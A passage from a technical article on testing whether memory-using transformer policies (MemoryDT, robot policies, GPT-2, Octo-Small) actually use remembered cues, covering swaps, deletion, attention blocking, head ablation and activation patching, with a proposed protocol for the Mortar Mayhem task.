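An early example is MemoryDT, a small decision transformer introduced in 2023 in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action, given the history and the reward the episode should earn. MemoryDT starts beside a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and has to turn towards the matching object at the end. In the follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, the researchers swapped key and ball in the first frame of a recorded walk and left the later frames unchanged. This usually reversed the network's preference between left and right.

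It failed to do so in one layout when the requested reward was high. The first post described odd behaviour in what appears to be the same layout. The policy is uncertain at the end of the corridor, and if it always takes its most likely action, it turns round, looks at the instruction again, and then walks to the correct object. Its success there is not evidence of memory, because it doesn't have to recall the first frame.

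Swapping the memory should also reliably change the action in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues, who gave robot policies two different pasts with an identical present, tested this on Put Back, a task in which the robot returns a block to its original place. Swapping the memory changed the action in all 64 pairs of histories. The robot headed for the correct place in 73% of decisions, but only 20 pairs were correct in both directions under all three random seeds.

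The robot was unreliable mainly at one of the four places, where it was right 12% of the time, compared with 87% to 98% at the others. If the four places were equally common, about half of the pairs included that one. A policy with a mediocre memory for every place could also average 73%, so results should be broken down by cue.

Zhang and colleagues used the same random seed for both memories in a pair, which matters for policies that sample their actions. On a physical robot, changing the seed moved the predicted joint angles about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. To check whether the policy was merely reacting to any change in its history, they also varied the route the arm had taken without changing where the block came from. Accuracy was nearly the same for both routes (75.3% and 75.7%).

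A swap can also fail to reveal memory if the researcher checks the action too early. In another of their experiments, the robot's movement just after the intervention was ambiguous in every case, but in all 24 continuations under each history, the robot later went to the place that history indicated.

### Taking the history away

Deleting the history is easier than constructing a matched pair, but the result is less specific. Success may fall because the policy needed the cue, because it needed something else in the history, or because an empty memory is unlike anything in training.

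Zhang and colleagues compared deletion with replacement on Put Back, using a policy called Mem-0:

| What happened to the stored history | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the robot's own past | 47 of 48 |
| Replaced with one from an episode with a different target | 0 of 48 |
| Cleared at an early stage | 5 of 24 |
| Cleared at a later stage | 6 of 24 |

The first row shows that the replacement procedure does little harm by itself. After clearing, success was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four places. After replacement, the robot went to the other episode's target all 48 times, which is much better evidence that the memory's content guides the robot.

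Restoring part of a deleted memory can narrow down what the policy needs. Mem-0 stores its 30 most recent observations and one older entry called the anchor. In the block-swapping task, 6 of 36 episodes succeeded after the whole store was cleared, compared with 26 when it was left intact. Putting back only the original anchor raised the number to 20, as did rebuilding the whole store. The recent observations had already refilled on their own by then, so the experiment doesn't show that the anchor alone would be enough.

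Gao and colleagues used a related comparison to decide when their robot should consult its memory. They trained one policy with memory always on and another with it always off, then measured how well each predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. They labeled a step "memory-required" if the policy without memory did significantly worse there. They used these labels to train a gate that turns memory on or off, then froze the gate and retrained the policy around it. The gate stayed off for 58% of the pushing task and was almost always off in tasks that don't need memory.

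This comparison identifies steps where history helps a network predict the expert's actions. It doesn't show that either policy uses a particular event, because the two errors come from separately trained networks. It can also miss a step if the current observation reveals the cue. Gao and colleagues therefore made the robot pause in the same pose in every demonstration of the colour-matching task, so that the policy without memory couldn't infer the cue from the arm's position.

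### Blocking one attention weight

To test a bright cell directly, the researcher sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight becomes zero and the rest of the row grows to fill the gap. If p is the blocked step, the new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{ip}} \qquad (j \neq p)$$

In the corridor, blocking the sign removes a weight of 0.83 and raises each of the other four from 0.04 to 0.25. The head's output changes by

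$$o'_i - o_i = A_{ip}\,(m - v_p), \qquad m = \sum_{j\neq p} A'_{ij}\,v_j$$

where m is the weighted average of the remaining value vectors. The change can be large even if the sign's value vector contains no colour information. It only has to differ from the others. The doors also now have six times their usual weight, and later layers may never have received such an output in training. A wrong choice after blocking could therefore mean that the network lost the colour or that the intervention disrupted something else.

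Setting the weight to zero without renormalising doesn't solve this, since the row then sums to 0.17 and the head's output shrinks. Combining blocking with a cue swap works better. Before blocking, the head's outputs for red and blue signs differ by 0.83 times the difference between their value vectors. After blocking, the outputs are the same, provided the sign is the only thing that differs. If the policy still picks the matching door in both cases, the colour must reach the decision another way, perhaps through another head or a relay. If the choice no longer depends on the colour, the direct lookup was necessary. As a control, the policy should still pick the matching door when the same procedure blocks a piece of bare corridor instead.

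### Disabling a whole head

Blocking tests one lookup, while disabling a head (ablation) removes everything the head contributes. The crudest method replaces the head's output with zeros, but this also removes parts that are the same in every episode, such as the doors' contribution in the corridor, which later layers may depend on. Replacing the output with its average over many episodes keeps these constant parts and removes the part that varies with the sign.

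The best example of attention maps paired with ablation comes from language models. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models and gave them a list of 500 tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. People who recall an item from a list tend to recall its neighbours next. The models showed a similar but more one-sided tendency, favouring the token that had come right after the repeated one. The probability they gave this token rose about tenfold during training. In some heads, attention likewise peaked one position after the earlier copy of the repeated token.

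The researchers disabled every head with an induction score above 0.01, about 5% of all heads, and the preference disappeared. (The threshold is low because the score is a share of attention over a long list. Before training, even the best-fitting heads averaged 0.0007.) Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in models trained on larger datasets.

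That control rules out the possibility that the model breaks whenever it loses 5% of its heads, so the experiment shows that the selected heads are necessary as a group for this effect on the output. It doesn't show what each head contributes, and the result comes from a GPT-2 model that continues a list rather than a policy that chooses actions.

Testing heads as a group also helps detect compensation, where one head makes up for the loss of another. Suppose two heads each bring a colour signal of strength 0.83 to the doors, positive for red and negative for blue, and the later layers need only 0.5 to choose reliably. Disabling either head leaves the policy's choice unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but disabling both makes the policy guess. A later head could also start carrying the colour signal only when an earlier one fails, because its queries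 depend on the earlier head's output.

### Copying a head's output between episodes

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the one it produced in another episode. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the procedure, which requires two inputs that differ in one key fact and lead to different answers. The researcher runs the network on the original input and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs it on the altered input twice, first normally and then with the saved output in place of the head's own. The usual measure is the difference between the scores of the two answers.

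In the corridor, this is the red door's score minus the blue door's. Suppose it is 4 with the original red sign and −4 with a blue one. With the blue sign still in the history, the researcher copies in the head's output from the red episode at the doors, and the score rises to 3. The head then restores

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{swapped}}{\text{original} - \text{swapped}} = \frac{3-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = \frac{7}{8} = 87.5\%$$

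of the effect. If the policy chooses only between the two doors, its probability of picking red goes from 1.8% to 95.3%, compared with 98.2% in the original episode. Measured in probabilities, the head would restore 97%. The score difference is more informative because probabilities hardly change once the policy is nearly certain.

Patching comes closest to testing whether the policy uses the cue through this head. It leaves the rest of the history unchanged, and the copied output is one the head produced in a normal episode. It can also reveal redundancy that ablation hides. In the previous example, patching one of the two heads leaves a red signal and a blue signal, each of strength 0.83. If they cancel and the score is 0, patching the head restores 50%, although disabling it had no effect.

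The percentages for different heads needn't add up to 100. If later layers need matching signals from two heads, patching either one alone might restore nothing, while patching both restores everything. Patching in the other direction, by copying the blue episode's output into the red one, is therefore also useful. If this breaks the original choice, the policy needs the head's output, whereas restoring the choice shows that the output is sufficient in that context.

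The first MemoryDT post reports patching experiments. In one layout, the requested reward was zero, so the policy was supposed to walk to the wrong object. Its score difference was −0.066, meaning it was undecided. Switching the instruction from key to ball changed the difference to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. Patching different positions suggested that information from the first frame, where the instruction is visible, goes directly to the position that predicts the final action. This fits the attention map of a first-layer head, in which later observations attend to that frame.

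The evidence is only suggestive. The original episode had no clear choice to restore, so a score of 100% would only mean that the policy was undecided again. The post also doesn't isolate the plotted head. In a test that changed the requested reward instead of the instruction, one feedforward block restored 87% of the effect and the next restored none. The post reports a suspected mistake and notes that such interventions take the network outside its training distribution.

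In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) more systematically patched Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current and previous camera images. At different layers, they replaced all of the previous image's activations with those from another episode. They also blocked attention from the action-producing positions to the previous image. Because the policy samples its actions, replacing the activations with identical copies still shifted the action by about 0.15, so they subtracted this baseline from the patching results.

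| Layer | Shift from patching, current image visible | Shift from patching, current image black | Extra shift from blocking when the image is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.041 |

With the current image fully visible, patching at layer 0 still shifted the action by 0.356, about three quarters of the shift with a black image. The policy therefore uses the past even when it can see the present, and the blackout only increases that use. Liao and Cao overstate the result when they conclude that the policy uses the past only as a fallback when it can't see the present. They also conclude that it stops reading the past by the middle of the network.

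A patch affects the action only if a later layer uses the patched activation, so its effect must decline to zero by the last layer. A small effect at layer 6 may mean that the network has already copied the relevant information elsewhere. The past image could still be decoded at that layer, so a probe can find information that no longer influences the action from that position.

Octo-Small is also a poor test of recall because consecutive images in its data are nearly identical. In a second policy, CronusVLA, the same kind of transplant moved the action towards the donor episode's action. Both experiments test the policy's overall use of past images, not the role of any one attention head.

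Patching copies everything in a head's output, which may include more than the cue. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* instead changes a single feature, a direction in the network's input vectors that separates "the instruction is a key" from "the instruction is a ball". Adding two decoy objects to the first frame was predicted to reverse this feature, and the decoys mostly produced 80% to 90% of the effect of actually swapping the instruction. Changing the feature directly had similar effects. The equivalent for a memory head would be to change only the colour component of its output.

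### A proposed protocol for Mortar Mayhem

These tests could show whether the supervised head in Yue and colleagues' network carries the commands. The protocol below is a proposal, not a reported experiment.

One test compares two episodes that differ only in the third command. In the first episode, the agent faces up when the third command is due, and that command is "left". In the second, the command is changed to "right" in all three images that show it (steps 9 to 11 on the benchmark's timetable). The first two commands are the same, so the agent reaches step 57 in the same place and facing the same way. The network has actions for turning left and right, so the score is the log-probability of turning left minus that of turning right. Similar pairs should cover all ten positions in the list and as many combinations of commands as possible.

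The swap comes first. If the score doesn't change sign, the policy isn't using the command at that step, and the head tests would have nothing to explain. As a control, changing the seventh command should have no effect on the action at step 57. Pairs that pass can then go through the following tests on the supervised head:

| Intervention | Expected if the head carries the command | Expected if it doesn't |
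|---|---|---|
| Block its attention to all three images of the command | The action no longer depends on the command | The action still follows the command |
| Replace its output with the average for that step | The policy guesses | The policy still obeys |
| Copy its output from the original episode into the twin | Close to 100% of the effect restored | Close to 0% restored |
| Copy its output from the twin into the original episode | The policy turns right | The policy still turns left |

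Blocking only one image would not be enough, because the head could get the same command from the next image. The control is to block three images of another command. For the ablation, the natural control is to disable the other head in the first layer, then the six in higher layers. These are too few to sample at random, but eight heads have only 255 possible combinations, so a researcher could disable each combination in turn.

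In rollouts, the number of commands completed is a better measure than success. A policy that guesses among five commands would complete 0.25 on average before its first mistake, while one that gets 80% right would complete about 3.6. The guessing policy would almost never finish all ten commands, and the more accurate one would do so only rarely. To test later commands, the researcher should leave the head on until the relevant step, because otherwise most episodes will end before reaching it.

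If disabling the head has no effect but patching restores half the effect, another head probably carries the same command. If blocking the seventh command's images does as much damage as blocking the third's, the network is reacting to the blocking itself. If patching works only when the researcher also copies the head's output at many earlier steps, the command probably reaches the current step through those earlier ones.

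Patching can require a lot of computation because every component and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. The computation is manageable here. Testing eight heads at all 236 input positions would take 1,888 patched runs per pair, but testing them only at the position where the network predicts the action at step 57 takes eight.

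The same tests would be more informative on networks where the answer isn't built into the training. In a vanilla transformer that solved the task, researchers could use them to find the heads that carry the commands without assuming any pattern. For each training run, they should choose heads on one set of pairs and test them on another, as they should when scoring maps.

The networks that succeeded despite displaced labels would be the hardest test for the heatmap. If the supervised head's map is smeared but patching the head restores nearly all of the effect, the head supports a working memory even though its map matches the expert matrix poorly. If patching the head restores none of the effect, the labels must have helped the network learn to remember through some other part.
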